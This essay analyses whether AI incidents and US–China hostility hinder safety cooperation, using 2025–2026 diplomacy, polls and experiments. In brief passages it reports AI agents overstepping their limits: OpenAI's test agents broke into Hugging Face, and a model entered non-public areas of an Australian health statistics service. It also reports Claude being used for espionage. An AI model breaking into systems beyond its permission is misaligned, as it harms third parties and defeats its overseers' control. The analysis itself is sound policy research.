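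A shared interest requires less of people, because two states have one whenever an agreement leaves both better off, whatever they think of each other. To see how much hostility such an agreement can survive, suppose a government values a deal at its own gain plus w times its rival's gain, where w is positive if it cares about the rival and negative if it wants the rival to lose. A warning line that prevents a disaster might be worth 10 units to each side. A government with w = −0.5 dislikes its rival's gain, but it still values the deal at 10 − 5 = 5 and signs. It would refuse only if w were below −1, meaning it disliked a gain for its rival more than it valued an equal gain for itself.

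Hostility matters more when the benefits are unequal. If the deal is worth 4 to the same government and 10 to its rival, the government values it at 4 − 5 = −1 and refuses, although the deal would leave it better off. Some of Tajfel's teenagers did the same when they gave up points to stay ahead. An AI agreement that mostly helps whichever country is behind could fail for this reason, while a warning line that helps both about equally could succeed.

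The calculation depends on each side expecting the other to keep its word. Hostile governments often don't expect that, so without the trust that a shared identity brings, they need inspections, or agreements that do them little harm if the other side cheats. The United States and the Soviet Union made such agreements while they were still each other's main enemy.

An incident can create a shared interest only if both governments think it could happen to them. As with rival companies, a fault in the technology would be more likely to create that interest than one developer's carelessness. If Chinese officials suspected that their own models had the same fault as an American one, they would have a reason to ask the Americans what went wrong, even if they disliked them intensely.

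## What followed the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic accused a group linked to the Chinese state of using its model Claude for espionage. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into another American company. If people turn against whoever they blame, the espionage should have made Americans more hostile to China, but the OpenAI accident should not have.

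Neither prediction fits what happened very well. Within a month of Anthropic's disclosure, President Trump loosened the limits on selling AI chips to China. Seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the US government formally accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models. Twelve days later, it offered China a system for exchanging warnings about AI incidents.

### Espionage blamed on China

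Anthropic announced on November 13, 2025 that a group it tied to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. This is the kind of incident most likely to support the claim, because it was deliberate and the suspect was America's main rival. But nobody died, and Americans had heard many earlier accusations of Chinese hacking, so it was probably much less shocking than a terrorist attack.

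Although the campaign had a clear foreign suspect, much of the American argument was about domestic regulation and Anthropic's motives. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, described the campaign as the work of a foreign adversary and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy was more worried about the technology, and warned that it would "destroy us" unless the country made regulating AI a priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, criticized Anthropic, which he suspected of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too little for others to check its account. China's foreign ministry said that China opposes hacking.

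The two governments' next moves had little to do with the espionage. Trump and Xi had agreed on a trade truce in South Korea two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. The day after the announcement, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping China's military against American targets, which Alibaba denied. But on November 24 Trump and Xi spoke by phone, and Trump accepted an invitation to Beijing. On December 8 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China after the United States tightened export rules in October 2023.

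The US government would hardly have sold China better chips at that moment if the espionage had made it more hostile. The espionage may still have had some effect, since Trump might otherwise have conceded even more, but the effect was too weak to outweigh the two countries' interest in trade.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety cooperation, because almost no cooperation existed beforehand. American and Chinese officials had held one formal meeting about AI, in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden, and none since Trump returned to office. Some restrictions on Chinese companies also predated the episode. In September 2025, two months before its disclosure, Anthropic had barred companies with majority Chinese owners from using its models.

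A later incident is a better test because it came after Trump and Xi had discussed holding official talks on AI, which it could have disrupted. In June 2026, a month after that discussion, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its most advanced models worldwide in response to a hacking incident linked to China, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Both governments kept planning the talks. Because the American measure affected an American company and its customers, including those in the US, it looks more like caution out of fear than retaliation out of anger.

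### An accident with no foreign suspect

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform where developers share AI models.

The AI companies mostly treated this as a danger to all of them. OpenAI slowed its work on advanced models while it improved its safeguards, according to Basu's *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), which ranks the episode among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI. By late August, OpenAI had also helped gather more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, behind an open letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for much larger AI-powered cyberattacks. However, companies that expect regulation have their own reasons to look cooperative.

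When an AI accident in the United States leads people to call for slower development, their opponents can answer that China won't slow down. ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) reports, for example, that Trump resisted a slowdown because it would help China catch up with American companies.

An incident can therefore draw attention to a rival whom nobody blames for it. The four premises leave this out because it doesn't involve attribution. It could matter a good deal, since almost any serious accident will prompt somebody to propose slowing down. It is hard to tell how much difference the break-in made. Trump had already said that the main thing in the AI race was beating China, so he would probably have opposed a slowdown anyway.

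In his essay of September 12, Amodei called for slower development and cooperation with China, but he also warned that America and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead, as quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). These positions are consistent if one thinks that only a country with a comfortable lead can risk slowing down, because restrictions on chips would then give it more time to work on safety. Officials in Beijing could easily see the same plan as a request to stay behind. Lim and Kok write that China says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could keep it from catching up, which helps explain why its foreign ministry condemned the essay even though it recommended working with China.

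The state-run magazine Beijing Review treated the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of weak AI governance in general, which is closer to the idea of a common danger, although Chinese media could have used the incident to portray American companies as reckless. Chinese commentary on the planned AI talks was more competitive. In late July, a week after the break-in was disclosed, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. They expected more American restrictions, and thought these would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Their explanation for the talks did not depend on what OpenAI's agents had done.

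The break-in did not divide people neatly by country either. The company at fault and its victim were both American, and the investigation used a Chinese model to help explain the accident. Around the same time, according to the Washington Examiner, officials in Washington were considering restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese open models such as Kimi K3.

### The dispute over copied models

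A dispute over copying did the most to sharpen official language in September. A developer can send a rival's model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities for much less than it cost to develop them. Laboratories routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the leading American companies forbid competitors from distilling their models. The ban is difficult to enforce because a customer collecting answers for training can look much like an ordinary heavy user.

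The dispute is older than either incident. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

On September 8, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies made the complaint official, accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns", as Lim and Kok report. The agencies said the campaigns had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless".

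Saying the Chinese government knew what the companies were doing is a much weaker charge than saying it ordered them to do it, but it still ties the companies to the state. The COVID-19 experiments suggest this link could be enough for Americans to blame China as a whole for the behavior of six businesses.

Copying also makes one kind of safety cooperation harder, regardless of how the two sides feel about each other. Detailed test results often contain a model's answers, so a government that thinks a rival can extract abilities from those answers has a practical reason not to share the results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning that an incident has happened reveals even less.

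### From a conversation in May to an incident channel

Acts of hostility and of cooperation alternated through the second half of 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi discuss official AI talks in Beijing |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in, and Reuters reports plans for US–China AI talks in September |
| September 8 | Three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models |
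| September 12 | Amodei publishes his essay |
| September 20 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposes an incident channel |
| September 25–26 | Both governments announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 16 | The United States announces tighter limits on China's access to AI chips |
| November 19 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |

Reports differ on whether the two leaders agreed in May to launch an official dialogue. Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed one but did not formalize it, while the Washington Examiner and Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, say they agreed to launch it. The most likely explanation is that they agreed in principle and left the date and format for later.

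Chow's article appeared on July 11, ten days before OpenAI's disclosure. In it, former American officials argue for the talks because Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities in AI. This reason for cooperating depends on rivalry, so a more suspicious government might want such talks more.

Contact continued through the September dispute. On September 7, the day before the American accusation, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster 凤凰卫视 (Phoenix Television). On September 20, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, proposed the incident channel and told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". The opposing hypothesis predicts that officials will say almost exactly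 this after a scare. The Chinese account was more reserved. Xinhua, the state news agency, put AI in the headline of *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) but, as ABC News notes, gave no details of what the two men had said about it.

The September summit produced more than early reports suggested. Kelly and colleagues wrote that it had ended without a formal AI agreement, but they last updated their article less than six hours before the publication of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results, late on the night of September 25. China's foreign ministry released its own statement the next day. The two accounts agree on the main points and differ in some details:

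| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Topic | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
| Testing before release and human control | On the agenda, according to Bessent | Not in the public summary |

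*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House statement that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. However, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) and EconoTimes describe a Chinese statement that still called it AI. In a crisis, the two governments could therefore disagree about what the channel covers. The chatbot that helped produce the false report about a Chinese ship was not superintelligent, so an American official might think that incident fell outside the channel while a Chinese official thought it fell within.

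Neither the United States nor China has said publicly what counts as a serious incident, who would answer a warning or what should happen next. EconoTimes separately reports that in June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the United States would have owed China a warning if the service had been Chinese. EconoTimes also cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

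Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the channel requires the two countries only to recognize that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. In the same article, the Singaporean researcher Manoj Harjani agreed that the channel would be easy to achieve, but he doubted that the two sides would use it well and expected little change in the competition itself. Both could be right, since the countries can set up such a channel with little trust, and it would do little to build more.

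### Whether the November talks took place

China's foreign ministry said on September 28 that it was ready to keep talking through the dialogue, according to Xinhua's Japanese service (*米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). But the two governments were slow to set a date. On October 8, when a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet, Mao referred the question to the responsible department (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*). There was also some confusion over whether the dialogue had already met, because the White House had referred to the "next" meeting, as if the talks in New York had been the first.

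Bessent was more definite in a speech on November 10, saying that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) on ChinaTechNews. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a date for a separate session.

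The days before the Shenzhen meeting were tense. The United States had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries, and when a reporter asked about it on November 16, Mao objected to dividing AI along ideological lines or forming "closed and exclusive" small circles (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The same day, the United States announced that it would further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

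Trump and Xi nevertheless met for an hour on November 19 and were conspicuously friendly. They hugged briefly, and Trump said there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). They agreed on little about AI that anyone could check. Xi said the countries should coordinate more closely on safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day, he told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes,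 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The leaders therefore talked about AI in November. It is unclear whether their officials held the meeting that both governments had promised, and Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention one. Bessent described the summit as a step in the dialogue, so Washington could count the summit itself as the promised meeting.

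### What the incidents can and can't explain

The two governments' leaders had already discussed holding talks when they spoke in May, so the idea did not come from the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters reported on July 21, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, that officials were already looking for a date before Xi's visit to Washington on September 24. The talks would very likely have gone ahead without the break-in.

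The break-in may have changed what the talks were about. In July, the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters that he expected the sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model. By September they were discussing warnings about incidents. The scare over escaped agents is an obvious explanation for the change, but one consultant's guess is weak evidence of the original agenda. Another scare could also explain it. CNN reported in September that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship, and its report described the sort of misunderstanding that Bessent later said he wanted to prevent. Resignations over safety at American laboratories added to the public alarm that month.

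The diplomatic calendar could also explain the channel. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November, and leaders like to have something to announce. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that both sides may want to start with something relatively easy so they can show results. He was talking about farm products, but an incident channel is also relatively easy to agree on, since no company has to give anything up for it.

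The hostile acts had causes other than the AI incidents. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) quoted a source familiar with the trade negotiations who said that China's "continued escalations will have consequences". The source was complaining about Chinese measures against American businesses, not the break-in. The accusations of September 8 continued a quarrel over copying that was more than a year and a half old. In November, press reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an alleged Chinese spy added to the friction. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese agent.

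Hostility and cooperation may have risen together because both were responses to better AI. As Chinese models caught up, China became a more dangerous competitor, and American officials had more reason to worry about copying and chips. China also became a more useful partner, because a country's warnings matter more when its models can do serious harm. Berkowitz makes a similar point about the September agreement, which he thinks acknowledged that China was a serious competitor. If so, threats and safety talks would increase together even in a year without a notable accident.

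Different parts of the US government also took different approaches. Security agencies made the accusations about copying, while the Treasury led the talks. One office can become more hostile without making another less cooperative, particularly if the president wants a successful summit.

This sequence is strong evidence against the simplest version of the fourth premise, that hostility prevents safety cooperation. The joint announcement of a channel came less than three weeks after the formal accusation. A weaker version, that hostility limits rivals to the least demanding forms of cooperation, could still be true. The two governments agreed to talk and to exchange warnings, but neither accepted a limit on what its companies may build. It is hard to attribute this to any incident, though, because Trump already opposed such limits for the sake of America's lead.

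The espionage and the Hugging Face break-in differed in much more than who was to blame, so comparing them cannot settle the matter either. In the eight months between the disclosures, models became more capable and the two leaders became more used to dealing with each other. The break-in also alarmed the AI industry far more than the espionage did. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of attribution from the effects of these other differences.

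### Opinion polls before and after

We can't reliably judge whether ordinary people became more hostile from the language of officials and journalists. Measuring public hostility would require polls with the same question shortly before and after an incident, and the best-known surveys on China are too infrequent for that.

American opinion of China was already softening before Anthropic disclosed the hacking campaign in November 2025. In the Pew Research Center's annual spring survey, the share of Americans who called China an enemy fell from 42% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' 2025 survey, 53% of Americans favored friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40% a year earlier. Even a large change between the spring polls before and after the disclosure would be weak evidence of the campaign's effect, because this trend, the trade truce, the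 easing of chip controls and the war with Iran that began in February 2026 could also have affected the results.

A survey already under way when the news broke would be much better evidence, as such surveys were for the terrorist attacks in Europe and New Zealand. The Chicago Council interviewed people for its 2025 survey between July 18 and July 30. If it kept to similar dates in 2026, OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 came during the interviews, and comparing answers from before and after it would show whether an American accident changed how Americans felt about China. A monthly survey that asked about both China and AI could do the same for later incidents.

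## Whether hostile framing lowers public support for cooperation

Without a survey that measured public opinion before and after an incident, the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers choose what people read about a rival. If the fourth premise applies to the public, people who have just read something hostile about another country should be less willing to cooperate with it than people who haven't.

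### Three messages about an arms race

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tried this with AI and China in a survey of 2,000 Americans, which they published in 2019, years before ChatGPT. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some people then also read one of three short news articles:

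- The nationalist article called for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The war-risk article warned that an arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint research and common safety standards, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

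Only the war-risk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with the statement on military investment by 27%. The nationalist article did not significantly reduce support for cooperation, which counts against the premise that hostile framing lowers it. The common-humanity article had no significant effect either.

Answers to the two statements were also almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so someone who wanted more military AI was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. Among those who favored cooperation, 29% also wanted more military investment.

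However, the people who read no article had still read about an arms race, so the experiment compares stronger rivalry framing with weaker rivalry framing. The nationalist article also did not accuse China of doing anything wrong. And Americans' opinions of both AI and China may have changed in the many years since then.

An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, suggests that talk of China can at least make people more eager to race. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% of Americans preferred policies to develop AI as quickly as possible, 14 points more than when first asked. But the pollsters put the question to the same people twice, so some may have guessed why they were asked again. Wanting faster development is also different from refusing an agreement, as Zhang and Dafoe's two statements showed.

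### Broken promises and tariffs

Hostile messages seem to reduce support for cooperation more when they describe something the other country has done. *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes* (Schweinberger, 2022) reports experiments with 4,181 people in the United States and China. Participants who read that a trading partner had broken its past promises on trade trusted that country less and were less willing to cooperate with it on trade. Reading about broken promises had a stronger effect than reading about kept ones, and it mostly didn't matter which country had broken them.

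In another experiment, misconduct in military affairs and human rights also reduced support for trade, while misconduct in environmental and cultural affairs had less effect. An AI incident could therefore damage cooperation on other subjects if people see it as a military matter. An incident channel also carries a risk, because a government that hides an accident after promising to give warning has broken its word, and the public may resent that more than silence from a government that had promised nothing.

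The most thorough experiments on a hostile act by a rival took place in China during the trade war with the United States. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, surveyed about 3,000 people online on each of three occasions. They reminded some participants, chosen at random, that the United States had raised trade barriers such as tariffs. Everyone then said what China should do with its own trade barriers, on a scale from 0 (increase them a lot) to 10 (decrease them a lot). The reminder made people more protectionist every time:

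| Survey | Relations at the time | Wanted higher barriers, without the reminder | Wanted higher barriers, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Truce in the trade war | 13% | 26% |
| July–August 2019 | Soon after a sharp escalation | 53% | 68% |
| April–May 2021 | New US president, tariffs still in force | 52% | 70% |

The average score fell by between two-thirds and nine-tenths of a point. If opinions follow a bell curve, the percentages imply an effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect of terrorism on hostility toward other groups. This is a large effect for a single sentence about a policy most participants had already heard of.

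In the first two surveys, Steinberg and Tan also ran experiments on technology. Participants who read a reminder of American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favor technology cooperation with foreign firms. In a survey of 1,216 people in Argentina, a similar reminder about tariffs reduced the share who supported freer trade by 7.6 percentage points. The reaction therefore also occurs outside China and on issues other than trade.

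People were randomly assigned to read the reminder or not, so this is better evidence than a correlation. Nationalism could make the same people resent American tariffs and oppose cooperation, but it can't explain the average difference between those who read the reminder and those who didn't.

The escalation may have had a larger effect than the reminders. Between the first two surveys, President Trump raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods, and the share of participants without a reminder who wanted higher barriers rose from 13% to 53%. Differences in age, education and similar traits did not explain the change. But different people answered each survey, and the escalation was not randomly assigned, so its effect is less certain than that of the reminders.

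### Whether people punish only the culprit

In the 2021 survey, Steinberg and Tan also asked what China should do about trade with the United States. The reminder lowered support for trade with the United States by only 0.17 points, compared with about 0.9 points for trade in general. They estimate that the wish to retaliate against the United States explains about 9% of the overall effect. They suggest that the rest is "generalized reciprocity", in which people mistreated by one party become less cooperative with everyone.

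Part of this may simply be because support for trade with the United States averaged only 2.6 out of 10 even without a reminder, so it had little room to fall. The order of the questions may also have mattered, but Steinberg and Tan calculate that even under an extreme assumption about question order, retaliation would still explain less than 40% of the effect.

If generalized reciprocity applies to AI, a hostile act by one country could reduce support for global agreements as well as for agreements with that country. For example, an American restriction on chips might make the Chinese public less interested in AI rules drawn up by the United Nations.

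Learning about existing commitments softened the reaction somewhat. In the second survey, some participants read about American tariffs and also that raising China's own tariffs would violate World Trade Organization rules. Their support for open trade was 0.4 points higher than among people who read only about the tariffs, though still lower than among people who read neither. AI has no comparable set of rules, so this restraint on retaliation is mostly missing.

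### Why a tariff is not an AI incident

A government imposes a tariff deliberately and announces it in public, so nobody has to investigate who was responsible or whether it was an accident. In the example of the imagined Midwest blackout, a tariff is much more like sabotage by a foreign government than like a faulty model. The experiments therefore don't include the step of attribution.

Tariffs also threaten only one side, and the natural response is to cooperate less on trade. Someone who wants to punish America can do so by raising China's tariffs. But a country that refuses warnings about escaped AI agents mainly hurts itself. An AI accident can also reveal a danger to both countries, which a tariff doesn't do.

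The technology experiments are closer to AI policy, but they are a better guide to chip restrictions than to accidents. They suggest that a government's response to an incident could matter more to the rival country's public than the incident itself. If an American model caused an accident and Washington responded by tightening its limits on what Chinese companies can buy, people in China would have a reason to resent the new limits, though the accident may have given them little.

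### National or international rules

Newer experiments are better evidence of which AI rules people prefer than of what changes their minds. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one of the largest, which they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. It was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between imaginary proposals that combine features at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's chances of being chosen. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

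Overall, people chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, but international over national rules by only about 3. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and American respondents had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg see this as a sign that people's preferences reflect their country's position in the competition.

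The two publics whose cooperation matters most are therefore the least enthusiastic about international rules. They don't necessarily reject such rules, since across the seven countries even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated each proposal separately. The proposals didn't say which countries would take part, so a Chinese respondent who preferred national rules may have been thinking of the United States, or may have wanted to keep control at home.

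Public support for an agreement seems to depend partly on who proposes it. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in six countries in 2024, including the United States and China. They asked about hypothetical agreements proposed by the United States, China, the European Union, the United Nations, or India and Brazil together, and respondents preferred those proposed by the United Nations. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might therefore win more support from both publics if a third party proposed it.

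Fear of AI may not push people toward international agreements. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation. People who already favored global cooperation over national sovereignty more strongly preferred international rules.

In a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), who report the survey in *Beyond Killer Robots*, had expected the opposite. They suggest that some people think their own army must have AI because it is dangerous. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were also more supportive. These are correlations, but they are a reason to doubt that an alarming incident would make the public want less military competition.

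### What Americans say they want

Polls can show whether hostility and opposition to cooperation usually go together, but not whether hostility causes the opposition. The answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The questions below come from three 2026 polls: YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (1,068 adults, May), Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (3,488 adults, June), and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (1,007 likely voters, June). The institute campaigns for more cautious AI development. All three polls took place before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

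| Question | Answers | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Should US companies share AI research with Chinese companies? | Should 10%, should not 53%, not sure 36% | YouGov |
| Should US companies share medical research with Chinese companies? | Should 39%, should not 31%, not sure 30% | YouGov |
| Should US ties with China become closer or more distant? | Closer 35%, more distant 15%, stay the same 22%, not sure 29% | YouGov |
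| How important is it for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI? | Extremely or very 43%, somewhat 34%, not too or not at all 22% | Pew Research Center |
| Should the United States coordinate with allies on AI standards? | Support 55%, oppose 26% | AI Policy Institute |
| Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | Agree 82%, disagree 8% | AI Policy Institute |

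People can dislike China and still want to deal with it. In the YouGov poll, 54% of Americans called China unfriendly or an enemy, but more than twice as many wanted a closer relationship as wanted a more distant one. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found that even people it classed as "China Hawks" favored closer economic cooperation over further separation, by 55% to 24%.

Fewer people support cooperation on AI than on medicine, though. The two YouGov questions on research differ only in the subject, and support falls from 39% for medicine to 10% for AI. Many people probably took the AI question as a proposal to give a competitor valuable technology. Nobody asked them about sharing a warning that a model had escaped, which would give away far less. The question about coordinating AI standards mentions allies, so its 55% doesn't measure support for coordinating with China.

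American voters also support both racing China and being cautious about AI, so a politician could cite public support for either. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in March 2025 a majority of registered voters wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's progress. When another survey made 2,702 voters choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

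But voters who accept stricter rules at home may still refuse an agreement with China. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. That distrust matters a great deal for a mutual pause and much less for a warning line. People may support a treaty despite such doubts if someone will enforce it. CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, presented people with arguments on both sides and then found that 74% of Americans wanted a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024.

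*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, which is the best evidence of how these attitudes fit together. In the survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 72% rated their concern about a Chinese lead that high. When asked whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, people most often answered "none of the above". Of those who chose some form of oversight, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

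People more worried about a Chinese lead were more likely to choose the US government. Each extra point of concern was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing it over "none of the above". But these people were not significantly less likely to choose a multinational partnership. People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose such a partnership, perhaps because they imagined America running it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) adds that worry about a Chinese lead did not depend on how familiar people were with AI. The worry seems to come mostly from what people think of China, so news about AI alone might not change it much.

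### Three small crisis experiments

A few people have tried putting an AI crisis in front of participants. In one pilot, 42 members of an online group with a strong interest in AI estimated the chances of four agreements between the United States and China within the next century. About half first imagined being the US president. In their scenario, a Chinese AI system had begun rapidly improving itself, China was hiding its intentions, and advisers recommended an immediate military strike. Of those who read the scenario, 38% authorized the strike. As a group they also gave higher estimates for every agreement:

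| Agreement | Without the crisis scenario | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on using AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centers | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause | 13% | 19% |
| Moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

The same researcher then ran two more pilots with Americans. One asked some of its 39 participants to consider whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI. The other had 40 participants and used a similar crisis scenario. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes toward cooperation. In the crisis scenario, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorized a strike, but the two groups' views on cooperation did not differ significantly.

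It is tempting to conclude that a crisis with a foreign culprit leaves support for cooperation intact, or even raises hopes for it. These pilots are far too small for that. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

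where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. With 21 people per group, the smallest effect that researchers can reliably detect is √(15.7 / 21), or about 0.86. That is more than three times 0.25, the average effect of terrorism on hostility. Detecting an effect of 0.25 takes 15.7 / 0.0625, or roughly 250 people per group. The more cautious estimate from the terrorism experiments, a correlation of 0.09, is equivalent to a d of about 0.18 and requires about 480.

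If the true effect were 0.25, a pilot with about 20 people per group would detect it only about one time in eight, so the two null results are almost uninformative. The first pilot's positive result was just significant (p = 0.040), but small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size. The first pilot also measured what people expected rather than what they wanted, and someone could think a frightening crisis makes a pause more likely but still oppose the pause. In the later pilots, support for a joint international project over a race already averaged 5.6 to 6.1 out of 7 at the start, so it couldn't have risen much.

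The pilots are worth following up, especially the hint that people can approve a strike and still favor cooperation. But a larger version would also need to vary the culprit. Everyone who read about the crisis read about a Chinese system, so these experiments can't separate fear of the AI from anger at China.

### The missing experiment

No known study has randomly assigned people both an AI incident and someone to blame for it, then measured their support for cooperation between rivals. The closest is *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), in which British and American participants read about a human user and an AI system that both contributed to hacking a bank account. The researchers varied what each one did, then asked participants to rate how much each was to blame, from 0 to 100. The study therefore measured blame rather than assigning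 it. The story included no rival country, and participants were not asked about cooperation.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give four groups the same account of the Midwest blackout and change only the stated cause. The first group would read that an American company had tested its agent badly, the second that a Chinese laboratory's model was faulty, the third that the Chinese government had ordered sabotage, and the fourth that investigators didn't know the cause. A fifth group would read about something unrelated, as a control. With 250 people per group, the experiment would need 1,250 participants, fewer than Pew surveyed in June.

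The questions should cover specific agreements, because people who reject a pause might accept a warning line. A second sample in China would need the roles reversed, with a blackout in a Chinese province and an American suspect. Until somebody runs this study, the evidence on public opinion supports a narrower claim than the fourth premise. Deliberate hostile acts and broken promises reduce support for cooperation, at least on trade and technology, while general talk of a race has done little to reduce it.

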